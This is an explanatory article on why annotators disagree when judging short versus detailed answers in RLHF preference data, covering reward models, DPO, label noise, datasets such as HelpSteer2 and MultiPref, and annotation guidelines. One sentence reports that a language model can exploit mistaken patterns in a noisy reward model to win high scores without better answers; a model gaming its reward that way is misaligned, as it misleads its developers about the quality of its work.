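# Annotator disagreement over short and detailed answers in preference data

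## What preference labels are and what counts as noise in them

A preference label records one person's judgement about which of two answers from a language model is better. The person is called an annotator, and the prompt with its two answers is called a preference pair. Developers collect many of these labels because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two. Training on these judgements is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

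Annotators often disagree, frequently over pairs in which both answers are correct but one is much longer. The short answer gives little beyond what the prompt asked for, while the detailed one adds explanation, context or examples. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" The short answer is "Canberra," and the detailed answer is a correct paragraph on Canberra and its founding. Three annotators score the short answer 4, 4 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 4.

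What a developer ought to do with the 2 depends on why the annotator gave it, and nothing in the number settles that.

### From a judgement to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes the standard pipeline. The researchers first trained a language model on example answers that people had written. Annotators from a team of about 40 contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking gave between six and 36 pairs. The researchers used these pairs to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that annotators would prefer. Finally, the language model wrote answers to further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model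 towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting far from where it had started.

No annotator takes part in that last step, so whatever the reward model learned from the labels, right or wrong, shapes the language model's training.

InstructGPT's annotators had not written the prompts themselves, so they had to infer what the user wanted, and two careful people can infer different things from "What is the capital of Australia?" To save money, the researchers sent most comparisons to a single contractor, although contractors who judged the same items agreed only about 73% of the time. Most disagreement therefore goes unrecorded in data of this kind. If the annotator who gave the 2 had been the only one to see "Canberra.", the record would contain only that 2, even though other annotators would have scored the answer differently.

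Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, later showed that a developer can train the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Their method, DPO, compares the model in training with a frozen copy of its starting point. An answer's score is higher the more probable it has become relative to the frozen copy. Training widens the gap in score between the answer the annotator chose and the one the annotator rejected. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, call DPO a standard objective by now and point out that, with no reward model in between, a reversed label directly affects the language model's training.

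### Scores and choices

Annotators can give a single answer an absolute score, as in the 4, 4 and 2, or make a pairwise choice by saying which of two answers is better, and sometimes by how much. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF, reports that developers commonly train on choices and keep scores as supplementary information. Even when annotators grade the strength of a choice on a five- or eight-point scale, developers often reduce the result to chosen or rejected. He also cautions that "chosen" means only better than the alternative shown, so both answers may be correct or both wrong. This applies directly to the Canberra example.

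Scores and choices carry different information, as two datasets from NVIDIA show. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) had at least three annotators score each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other attributes, including verbosity, which means how wordy an answer is for what the prompt calls for. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) published choices between those same answers. Annotators had to say which answer was better, from "slightly better" to "much better", unless they declared both invalid. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, the annotators' combined choice still favoured one of them in 45.5% of cases.

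Equal scores can hide a preference. Suppose all three annotators gave the paragraph a 4, and two of them also gave "Canberra." a 4. The third, who scored "Canberra." lower, would presumably choose the paragraph. The developer can't tell from the scores which answer the other two would choose if they had to. The vote could be 3–0 for the paragraph or 2–1 for the single word.

To turn choices into a reward model's scores, developers mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B as the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

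P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores that the reward model returns, and their scale is unrelated to the annotators' 0 to 4 scale. If the reward model scores "Canberra." 1.39 higher than the paragraph, then exp(−1.39) is about 0.25, and the model predicts that annotators will choose the short answer 1 / 1.25, or 80%, of the time. Equal scores give 50%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to both doesn't change the prediction.

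Training uses the rule in reverse, to find the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. It does this by minimising the loss, the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the rule assigns to those choices. At a gap of 1.39, each choice of the short answer adds −ln 0.80, about 0.22, to the loss, and each choice of the paragraph adds −ln 0.20, about 1.61. If four of five annotators choose the short answer for this pair and one chooses the paragraph, the total loss from their choices is lowest at that gap.

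A four-to-one split in favor of the short answer has at least two explanations. All five annotators may prefer the short answer on reflection, with one having chosen the other by mistake, or the fifth may really prefer the detailed one. In both cases, Bradley-Terry gives the short answer an 80% probability of being preferred, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.39, so the gap alone can't be used to distinguish a labeling mistake from a real difference of opinion.

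### Label error and diverging preference

A label error is a label the annotator would withdraw after checking it carefully under the same instructions. A diverging preference is a disagreement that remains after both annotators have understood the task and checked the facts.

The score of 2 could be a label error or a real preference. It is an error if the annotator clicked on the wrong number, or if she believed that the capital was Sydney, marked "Canberra." down as wrong, and would change the score to 4 after checking. But she may know that the capital is Canberra, have read the instructions carefully, and think that one word is a poor reply to someone who is evidently learning geography. In that case she would give it a 2 again if shown the item again, and her score reflects a preference that her two colleagues don't share.

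The phrase "under the same instructions" matters in the first definition because the same rating from the same person can count as an error in one project and as a preference in another. If the instructions tell annotators not to mark down a correct answer for brevity, her 2 breaks a rule, and she would presumably withdraw it once someone pointed the rule out. If they say only "rate how helpful the answer is", there is no rule to break.

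This definition of error is closest to one tested in *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024). The task there was different: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons, including their own, without names attached. A label counted as an error if the annotators who gave it no longer stood by any of their reasons for it. The annotators stood by 1,712 of their 1,933 explained labels, or 89%. Even so, 188 of the 500 items had at least one error. With the errors removed, the items still had an average of 1.5 different labels each.

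Both kinds of disagreement were present, often in the same items. The proportions won't carry over to preference data, because the researchers drew their items from a collection that earlier annotators had already disagreed about, and because an annotator who reads three colleagues' reasons may change a label after being persuaded, not only after noticing a mistake. The procedure does carry over, since it separates error from variation by going back to the person who gave the label.

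*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) distinguishes errors from disagreement differently. It defines an error as a contradiction within the record, such as a chosen answer with a lower quality grade than the rejected one. It defines disagreement as annotators accepting the same winner but differing over how good each answer is. A developer can apply this test without consulting anyone, which is a considerable advantage. But it doesn't cover two annotators who choose opposite answers for good reasons, as happens when they compare a short answer with a detailed one.

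Three labels are too few to distinguish real disagreement from a mistake unless someone checks them again. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels with three annotators per post, acknowledges that a 2–1 split may come from a real difference in where people draw the line or from one person misreading the post. Likewise, without a further check, a developer can't tell which explains the 4, 4 and 2.

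The rating of 2 may also express no settled view at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on. It names routine factual replies as content that gives annotators little to have a preference about, though they still have to enter a number. An annotator with no real preference who enters 2 today might enter 4 next week. The paper also observes that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator and actionable to another. Those annotators are measuring different things, and the remedy is a clearer question.

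### Dissent as noise and dissent as information

Label noise is variation in labels that does not reflect the quality being measured. Errors count as noise by any account, as do arbitrary choices by annotators who have no preference. Whether diverging preferences also count is disputed, and Lambert still lists it as an open question in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF.

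On one view, the dissenting 2 is noise. Some answers do serve the prompt better than others, each annotator judges this imperfectly, and if their mistakes are independent, averaging over enough annotators brings the estimate closer to the truth. Ghafouri and colleagues, who are critical of much current practice, accept this view as reasonable where annotators understand the criterion in the same way, hold stable views and use a form that does not distort those views. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that reward models trained on noisy data memorise mistaken patterns, which the language model then exploits for high scores without writing better answers. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues left pairs out of training when annotators' choices averaged out near zero, because such pairs "may introduce noise". In practice, somebody also has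 to settle on a target, because a model that doesn't know who is asking has to give one answer.

Cho and colleagues refine the earlier assumption that a label is either right or wrong. Their method treats each label as correct, reversed or a tie, and discourages the model from learning a strong preference in either direction from ties. But a tie poorly describes two annotators with firm but opposite preferences.

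On the other view, the 2 is information about users. One user may prefer a detailed answer that another finds too verbose, as a recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), points out. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined pairs from two datasets on which annotators had picked different sides. They concluded that most of the disagreement came from individual preferences, and that verbosity was the most frequent cause. (Their "diverging preferences" include disagreements that stem from errors, so the term is broader there than in the definition above.) If they are right, averaging the scores does not cancel out errors. The mean of 4, 4 and 2 is 3.33, which no annotator gave and which describes neither the people who want one word nor the person who wants a paragraph.

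Even a factual question can have more than one valid answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of the year of Malaysia's independence, which is 1957 for the Federation of Malaya, though Malaysia itself was formed in 1963. They argue that pooling labels is sound when disagreement is error but fragile when more than one reading is valid. In their study, 20 Malaysian participants marked answers as acceptable or not, with three participants judging each prompt. For 85 of 107 prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by a majority. The sample is small, the researchers chose prompts where background might matter, and a participant who accepts two answers may still prefer one. Still, the result shows how much information can be lost when a label records only one winning answer. All three annotators in the Canberra case might call both answers acceptable.

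The two views conflict less than their slogans suggest, because each is right about some labels. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, 2025) applies this idea in a statistical model that uses annotators' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while keeping disagreements that follow a pattern across groups. This works only if taste correlates with something the developer has recorded about the annotators, and a preference for short answers may not.

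Keeping a mistaken label that favours the detailed answer trains the model towards detail that no one wanted, but discarding a sincere one fails the users who did want it. A developer will have trouble noticing the second error, because removing dissenting labels raises agreement among the rest whether those labels were mistaken or sincere.

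## Why annotators score the same answer differently

The annotator who gave "Canberra." a 2 may dislike one-word answers, or she may give almost every answer a 2. A developer can keep these possibilities apart by writing each score as a sum:

S = Q − H + T·D + E

S is the score that one annotator gives one answer. Q is the answer's quality, which in this sum is the same for every annotator. H is the annotator's severity, the number of points she takes off every answer. T is her taste for detail, the number of points she adds when an answer is detailed (negative if detail annoys her). D is 1 for a detailed answer and 0 for a short one. E is a momentary error, such as a wrong click, that changes with each judgement.

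Suppose that "Canberra." has a quality of 4 and the paragraph a quality of 3, and that three annotators make no errors:

| Annotator | Severity | Taste for detail | Score for "Canberra." | Score for the paragraph | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | "Canberra." |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | "Canberra." |
| Cleo | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | the paragraph |

Ana and Ben disagree about both scores, but 4 − 3 and 3 − 2 are both 1, so they make the same choice. Ben's severity lowers his two scores equally and drops out of the comparison. Cleo is as severe as Ben and gives "Canberra." the same 3, but her taste for detail raises only the paragraph's score, and she chooses the paragraph. For any one annotator, the difference is

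S(short) − S(detailed) = Q(short) − Q(detailed) − T + E(short) − E(detailed)

Differences in severity no longer affect the result, but taste and both errors still do. If Ben misreads the prompt and gives "Canberra." a 1, he chooses the paragraph, as Cleo does, and their recorded choices are identical. Asking both of them again next month would probably show the difference, because Cleo should still prefer the paragraph and Ben is unlikely to misread the prompt again. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, lists fatigue, item order and settling for a merely adequate answer among the things that change responses over time.

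The sum is only a rough description. If a lenient annotator gives both answers the top score, her scores don't show which one she prefers. A fixed severity also can't capture the difference between annotators who use the whole scale and those who stay in its upper half. Finally, the scores can't separate quality from a taste that everyone shares. Taste causes disagreement only when it differs between annotators, so if they all add a point for detail, the data look the same as if detailed answers were one point better.

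### Disagreement in two preference datasets

*Diverging Preferences* covers two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues counted the cases where annotators preferred different answers, so differences in how harshly annotators score explain little of what they found.

MultiPref has about 10,000 preference pairs, each labeled by four annotators. Each annotator chose an answer or declared a tie, and marked any preference as significant or slight. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), which also uses the dataset, two of the four annotators on each pair had a graduate degree in the relevant field and two were crowd annotators, who do small paid tasks online.

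About 12,000 pairs came from HelpSteer2, including some left out of the public release because annotators disagreed too much. HelpSteer2's annotators scored the answers instead of choosing between them, so Zhang and colleagues took the difference between each annotator's two scores. They counted a gap of one point as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

A pair counted as diverging if annotators favoured different answers, unless every label was a tie or a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Annotators significantly preferred opposite answers in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. The gap between 39% and 24% is weak evidence about which annotators were more careful, because MultiPref annotators chose between answers directly, and a pair with more annotators is more likely to include one who disagrees.

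Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and grouped the causes of disagreement into ten categories in four classes: unclear tasks, response style, refusals and errors. Three of the researchers then assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset, allowing more than one per pair. The table gives the frequencies they reported.

| Cause | What differs between the answers or their readers | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
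|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Each answer fits a different valid reading of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail, explanation or example is welcome | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much knowledge the answer assumes | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether a safety concern justifies refusing | 16% | 0% |
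| Capabilities | Whether the model should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two refusals | Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Factual mistakes or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160%, so an average pair has roughly 1.6 causes. The example for verbosity shows how causes can overlap. A user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer goes through a numbered list of factors in 356 words, while the other says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. An annotator might reject the longer answer for its length or for its list. The user also doesn't say who will receive the necklace, so someone else could reasonably have coded the cause as an unclear task.

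The three researchers often, but far from always, assigned the same causes. Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as a match. Krippendorff's alpha, which gives credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. The samples are also small, and even with 100 pairs, sampling error alone would give the 38% a margin of almost ten percentage points either way. Verbosity was probably the most common cause in both datasets, but its exact share is uncertain.

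### The reasons annotators write down

Zhang and colleagues inferred causes from the texts, but the annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference had to explain their choices in their own words. Wang and colleagues took one explanation per pair, 6,618 in all, and used a language model to classify whether each one discussed a given topic. Verbosity or succinctness came up in 23.6% of explanations, compared with 77.5% for helpfulness, 61.4% for correctness or completeness, and 30.3% for coherence or clarity. A search for keywords such as "concise" and "detailed" found mentions of verbosity in only 4.0% of explanations, but it covered only words among the 500 most frequent, so it must have missed many mentions.

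The 23.6% covers only annotators who agreed with the outcome, because Wang and colleagues drew each explanation at random from those whose own choice matched the combined one. It also misses some comments about detail. A single question covered both correctness and completeness, so an annotator who preferred the Canberra paragraph for covering more ground could count towards the 61.4% without being counted as mentioning verbosity. However, annotators had instructions to penalise unnecessary verbosity, which may have prompted some of them to mention it.

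The figure is consistent with the 38% and 44% in Zhang and colleagues' table. Those percentages describe only pairs on which annotators disagreed, and length may well come up more often there than in preference judgements generally.

### How a correct short answer divides annotators

Annotators have to guess who is asking, and they may guess differently. Someone filling in a crossword needs only "Canberra", while a pupil writing about Australia may want the paragraph. The categories for unclear tasks and complexity in Zhang and colleagues' table fit this explanation. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models from carefully checked preference data, also reports that its trained annotators repeatedly met pairs they couldn't confidently decide, and lists "varying expectations around informativeness" among the reasons. This evidence is good but circumstantial. A direct test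 would be to state the user's purpose in the prompt and see whether annotators disagreed less.

Annotators also differ over what makes an answer complete. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) recruited eight qualified crowd annotators, five of whom judged each answer to a question about a news article. They rated the answer as complete or as missing minor, major or all relevant information, and explained why. Even on whether an answer was complete or incomplete, agreement was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure related to Cohen's kappa, for groups of annotators) of 0.328.

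In one case, several annotators noticed that an answer failed to mention that some sherpas might not return, but they disagreed about whether the omission was minor or major. They had all read the article and found the gap, so ignorance and inattention don't explain the disagreement. Some of it may arise because some annotators grade more harshly than others. An annotator who calls every omission major would do so for both answers in a pair, so her choice between them needn't differ from anyone else's. These annotators also had an article to check the answer against. They might disagree more about a question that comes without one, such as a question about a capital city.

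A short answer may also lose points because it gives no visible support for its claim. If an annotator vaguely remembers Sydney as Australia's capital, the answer "Canberra" gives them no reason to reconsider, but a longer answer might explain that the country built a new city to be its capital. The evidence for this is indirect. Of the HelpSteer2-Preference explanations, 13.3% discussed how well supported the answers were. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of people evaluating language-model answers over several rounds, reports that participants relied on surface cues such as length and the number of references, and that all of them wanted more explanation than the prompt had asked for. Neither result separates the effect of support from the effect of length. Testing this would require adding a source or a reason to a short answer while holding the rest constant.

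Length can also make an answer harder to check. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) reports interviews with annotators, mostly computer science graduate students, who found it hard to judge correctness on unfamiliar topics and said that paragraph-long answers made the task harder. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which covers text annotation in general, found that human coders disagreed more on longer texts, though the analysis couldn't establish why. When annotators disagree over a short answer and a detailed one, the reason may be that the detailed one is harder to check. Everyone can evaluate "Canberra." at a glance, but one annotator may read a whole paragraph and another only its first sentence.

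Finally, annotators may take detail as a sign that the writer knows the subject or made an effort. The nearest evidence concerns tone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively, or in simple or complex language. One group of crowd annotators scored the answers for overall quality, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. Perceived quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. These correlations don't show that assertiveness raised the scores, since good answers may simply sound more assertive.

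The researchers checked a subset of the answers themselves and found that crowd annotators missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the annotators reported more. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

This supports the idea that annotators can mistake an assertive tone for knowledge, but it doesn't show that length has the same effect. The answer "Canberra." is short but assertive, so an annotator swayed only by tone might like it. It is plausible that annotators also reward an answer for looking like hard work, but none of these results tests that.

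Annotators may not know that tone affects them. Only 0.3% of the HelpSteer2-Preference explanations mentioned authoritativeness or assertiveness. Those annotators judged different answers under different instructions, so tone may have swayed them less. But Hosking and colleagues caution that asking people to justify their judgements is unlikely to reveal all their biases. The same caution applies to the 23.6% of explanations that mentioned verbosity.

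### Experts and crowd annotators

Expertise changes which errors annotators notice and, to some extent, what they value. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, and edited them where necessary. The versions were about 50 or 100 words long, and some contained deliberate mistakes. A group of 377 crowd annotators compared them in pairs. Twenty people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, whom the researchers called experts, judged a sample of 200 comparisons.

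Wu and Aji summarised the choices as Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The gap between two versions' ratings predicts the share of points each should win, with a tie worth half a point. The prediction uses the same logistic function as the Bradley-Terry model, scaled so that a gap of 400 means odds of ten to one.

The crowd annotators' choices gave the short correct answers a rating of 970 and the longer answers with several major factual errors a rating of 1025, so the longer answers should take about 58% of the points against the short correct ones. The experts' choices reversed the order, with ratings of 1029 for the short correct answers and 892 for the longer, wrong ones, so the short answers should take about 69% of the points.

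When both answers were correct, crowd annotators and experts both preferred the longer one, and by similar margins. Crowd annotators rated it 1091 against 970 for the shorter answer, and experts rated it 1162 against 1029. Both gaps imply that the longer answer should take about two-thirds of the points against the shorter one. When the researchers asked about helpfulness separately, experts favoured longer answers more strongly than crowd annotators did. The experts' preference for short correct answers over long wrong ones therefore seems to come from catching mistakes rather than from a general preference for brevity.

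These results have limits. The experts' ratings are imprecise because their 200 comparisons were spread over 66 possible pairings, about three each. Wu and Aji also point out that level of detail was one of the criteria they had asked for, and a 100-word answer can include more useful detail on a question such as how to deal with stress than on the Canberra question.

Crowd annotators sometimes prefer shorter answers. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues hired specialists in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to compare long answers and explain their choices. The researchers read 50 of these explanations alongside 50 from crowd annotators who had worked on WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI question-answering project. The specialists mentioned factual accuracy more often (36 times to 20) and more often gave completeness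 as a decisive reason (12 to 6). The crowd annotators more often cited conciseness and specific detail, and preferred shorter answers that got to the point, even when these might be incomplete. Both groups cared most about whether an answer was easy to follow.

The two studies measured different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict Wu and Aji's. Wu and Aji recorded choices between answers of 50 and 100 words. Xu and colleagues analysed stated reasons for choices between much longer answers, and their two groups judged different questions. An annotator could easily want more than 50 words but fewer than 350. In both studies, non-experts gave more weight to qualities they could see without knowing the subject, which may or may not favour the short answer, depending on the pair.

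Experts also disagree with each other. When multiple specialists in a field judged the same pairs, Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to specialists weighing the same properties differently, not to bad judgment. MultiPref's mix of experts and crowd annotators may account for some of its conflicting choices, but an all-expert dataset would have conflicts too.

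### How much of the disagreement is error

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors, because factors such as verbosity, complexity and unclear prompts influenced over 75% of the cases. Their evidence supports the weaker claim that most diverging pairs contained a difference over which reasonable people could disagree. It is harder to establish that this difference led these annotators to disagree, because the researchers assigned the causes afterwards without asking them.

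The high rate of disagreement can't settle the question, because errors alone could produce it. Suppose that four annotators all prefer the same answer, and that each records the opposite choice by mistake with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that their recorded choices conflict is

1 − (1 − p)⁴ − p⁴

At p = 0.12, this comes to 40%, about the share of diverging pairs in MultiPref. For three annotators, the same calculation gives about 25% at p = 0.09, close to HelpSteer2's 24%. The calculation shows only that a modest error rate can make a large share of pairs look contested. It ignores ties and the rule that excluded slight preferences, so it doesn't estimate how often annotators actually made mistakes. Pairs on which annotators had strong and opposite preferences are harder to explain this way, though an annotator who missed a factual error could produce one.

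The taxonomy isn't designed to detect mistakes such as a wrong click or a skipped paragraph. Its error category covers faults in the answers, such as a false statement that one annotator noticed and another didn't. Because the answers don't show an annotator's mistake, a researcher looking for a cause will often find a difference in length and attribute the disagreement to that. The frequencies would be more informative if the researchers had coded pairs on which annotators agreed in the same way. If 40% of those also differed in verbosity, the 38% in MultiPref would explain very little about why annotators disagreed.

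Some disagreements that appear to be about length may be about facts. Crowd annotators missed many errors in the studies by Wu and Aji and by Hosking and colleagues, so one annotator may reject a detailed answer because of a mistake that another overlooked. A researcher who also overlooks the mistake would see two acceptable answers of different lengths and attribute the disagreement to verbosity.

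Annotators can also let a poor overall impression of an answer affect a specific judgement. This seems to have happened when Hosking and colleagues showed annotators some answers that belonged to a different prompt. The annotators marked more factual errors in them, although the instructions had asked them to judge the facts regardless of the prompt. An annotator who dislikes one-word answers might likewise mark "Canberra." down for correctness, and her taste would then look like a factual error.

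Still, a substantial part of the disagreement is probably sincere. The specialists in Xu and colleagues' study spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, wrote a paragraph defending each choice, and disagreed anyway. Wadhwa and colleagues' annotators found the same omission and disagreed about its importance. Carelessness doesn't explain either result well. But these people worked under better conditions than most annotators do, so a developer can't use their disagreements to estimate what share of an ordinary dataset's conflicts are label errors. That would require taking a sample of conflicting pairs back to the annotators who judged them, much as *VariErr NLI* did with its labels.

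## Writing instructions and forms for judging short and detailed answers

A developer can prevent some disagreement by telling annotators who is asking and how much a complete answer should contain. But a rule about length also decides a matter of taste for them. If the instructions had told Cleo to choose the shorter of two correct answers, she would have chosen "Canberra." as Ana and Ben did, and the developer would not have learned that she likes detail.

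### What to ask

The question "Which answer is better?" doesn't specify for whom. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want language models to use remembered information about a user, participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive. That wording suits a developer who wants to learn about tastes, because each participant knows her own best. A developer who wants consistent labels can instead describe a user and ask which answer would serve that user better. Annotators then have less to guess, though the quality of the description limits the quality of the labels.

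Annotators who judge answers to their own prompts don't have to guess how much detail the prompt's writer wanted. Lambert treats it as an open question whether the same person should write prompts and judge the answers, because people may reward answers that flatter them.

### Defining the scales

Wang and colleagues' published guidelines for HelpSteer2 define its five 0-to-4 scales: helpfulness, correctness (which includes completeness), coherence, complexity of language, and verbosity. Annotators also marked each answer as safe or unsafe.

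The verbosity score measures an answer's length relative to the prompt, not its quality. A 0 means the answer is as concise as it can be and adds nothing to what the prompt requested. A 2 means average length, and a 4 means the answer is particularly long for the prompt, whether from repetition or useful detail. Two answers with the same number of words can therefore get different scores if their prompts differ. "Canberra." gets a 0 and the paragraph perhaps a 3 or 4. Annotators can agree on both scores even if one loves the paragraph and another finds it tiresome.

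Their difference should then appear under helpfulness. A 4 means the answer completely fits the spirit of the prompt, a 3 that it leaves some room for improvement, and a 2 that it misses the user's overall goal in some way. Length isn't part of these definitions, so annotators have to work out its effect from the examples.

In one example, the prompt contains a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it includes any religious comments, "Yes or No?" One answer is "No". The other is "There are no religious comments in the paragraph." The guidelines give these scores:

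| Scale | "No" | Full sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4 | 3 |
| Correctness and completeness | 4 | 4 |
| Coherence | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity | 0 | 1 |
| Verbosity | 0 | 2 |

The full sentence most likely lost a point because the user asked for one of two words. Both answers get a 4 for correctness, so an error or omission can't explain the difference, and the sentence's verbosity score is only 2. But an annotator could also conclude that the shortest correct answer deserves a 4 and that anything longer loses a point, in which case the Canberra paragraph gets at most a 3. If the example is only about respecting the form that the user asked for, the paragraph could still get a 4, because "What is the capital of Australia?" doesn't specify a form. An example meant to teach a rule about length needs a prompt that doesn't specify a form.

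The scale that combines correctness and completeness is harder to apply to short answers. A 4 requires an accurate answer with no necessary details missing, while a 3 allows a small amount of missing information. "Canberra" is correct, but whether it is complete depends on what counts as necessary. An annotator who thinks the user needs only the name should give it a 4, while one who thinks a proper answer includes a sentence of context can fairly give it a 3. Both scores follow the instructions, but a developer who sees them might think the second annotator doubted the fact.

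Annotators could also tick boxes such as "contains incorrect information" and "key information is missing", which helps a little, because a 3 with the second box ticked clearly isn't a dispute about the fact. But an annotator who takes off one point for a small omission may not consider it "key", and so may tick nothing. Doubt about completeness may also lower the helpfulness score, as the two scales had a correlation of 0.94 across the dataset. Asking separately whether everything in the answer is true and whether the answer gives what the prompt asked for would avoid the ambiguity.

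A developer also can't assume that annotators on another project understood "verbosity" the same way. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) used HelpSteer2 data but defined verbosity for its crowd annotators as how appropriate an answer's length is, neither too short nor needlessly long. A high score then means the length is appropriate, so "Canberra." might get the highest score for the same brevity that earns it a 0 in HelpSteer2. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), which compares mathematical proofs, defines verbosity as how much text an answer uses to express the same content. That definition works for two proofs of one theorem but works badly for the Canberra pair, because the longer answer has more content.

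### Choosing between two good answers

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues told annotators to choose between answers using four criteria, in order of priority: following the prompt's instructions, correctness, formatting, and clarity. Length came under clarity, where annotators had to penalise verbosity and irrelevant information. If two answers tied in every other respect, annotators had to choose the shorter one.

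These rules still allow either choice for the Canberra pair. Both answers follow the prompt and are true, but the guidelines treat an incomplete answer as less correct than a complete one, so an annotator who considers the one-word answer incomplete can choose the paragraph as more correct. If she considers both answers complete, she may go on to compare their clarity, where an explanation can count in an answer's favour and irrelevant information counts against it. She could treat the story of Canberra's founding as either, depending on who she thinks is asking. She applies the rule that the shorter answer wins only if she finds no other difference, after she has already judged completeness and relevance, the points on which annotators disagree.

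Annotators may also learn something from the published examples that differs from the rules. One prompt is a request to describe photosynthesis, how light intensity affects it, and how plants have adapted. The first answer has about 250 words, with numbered stages and a list, and the second has about 120 words in plain paragraphs. The model verdict is that the longer answer is slightly better because of its style, formatting and additional facts.

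This doesn't contradict the tie-break, since formatting had already separated the two answers. The additional facts are harder to reconcile with the rules. Annotators were to say "slightly better" only if the answers didn't differ in correctness, which includes completeness, so the facts shouldn't have counted toward that verdict. In another example, about renewable energy, the verdict again depends on additional information, although the winning answer is only seven words longer. An annotator who learns mainly from examples would conclude that extra facts are a merit and might choose the Canberra paragraph for that reason. But a request to describe and explain a process invites more detail than a request for a name. Guidelines could make this clear by including an example of each.

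*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) revised the rules for a larger dataset. Verbosity normally has no direct effect on the choice, because a good answer can be succinct or verbose. Annotators penalise irrelevant detail under coherence, and answers too short to include important information under correctness. This is an improvement, since an annotator has to identify a fault and can't simply object to the length.

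The instructions are still inconsistent about length. One passage lets annotators use length to choose between otherwise equal answers without specifying which to prefer, while another specifies the shorter one. The definition of the highest helpfulness score also excludes answers with unnecessary information, and helpfulness is the main basis for the choice. An annotator who considers Canberra's founding unnecessary therefore can't give the paragraph the highest score, so length still affects her choice.

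*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a simpler rule. Its annotators judged correctness first and considered length, fluency, politeness and formatting only to break ties. This rule specifies when length may count, but the developer still has to decide whether to favor the longer or the shorter answer.

Some evidence suggests that annotators respond to wording of this kind. For programming prompts, Wang and colleagues told annotators to consider whether the code had enough comments. 38.0% of the annotators' explanations for these prompts contained a word about length or detail, compared with 31.3% for general prompts. They think the instruction probably caused the difference. But the answers and explanations were also longer for programming prompts, so the comparison can't show how much the instruction mattered.

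### Scores and choices

Asking annotators to choose between answers removes the effect of how harshly each annotator scores, and it can separate answers that would receive equal scores. Wang and colleagues found in early experiments that choices calculated from the gaps between scores worked comparatively poorly for training Bradley-Terry models. Neither point shows that annotators agree more when they choose than when they score.

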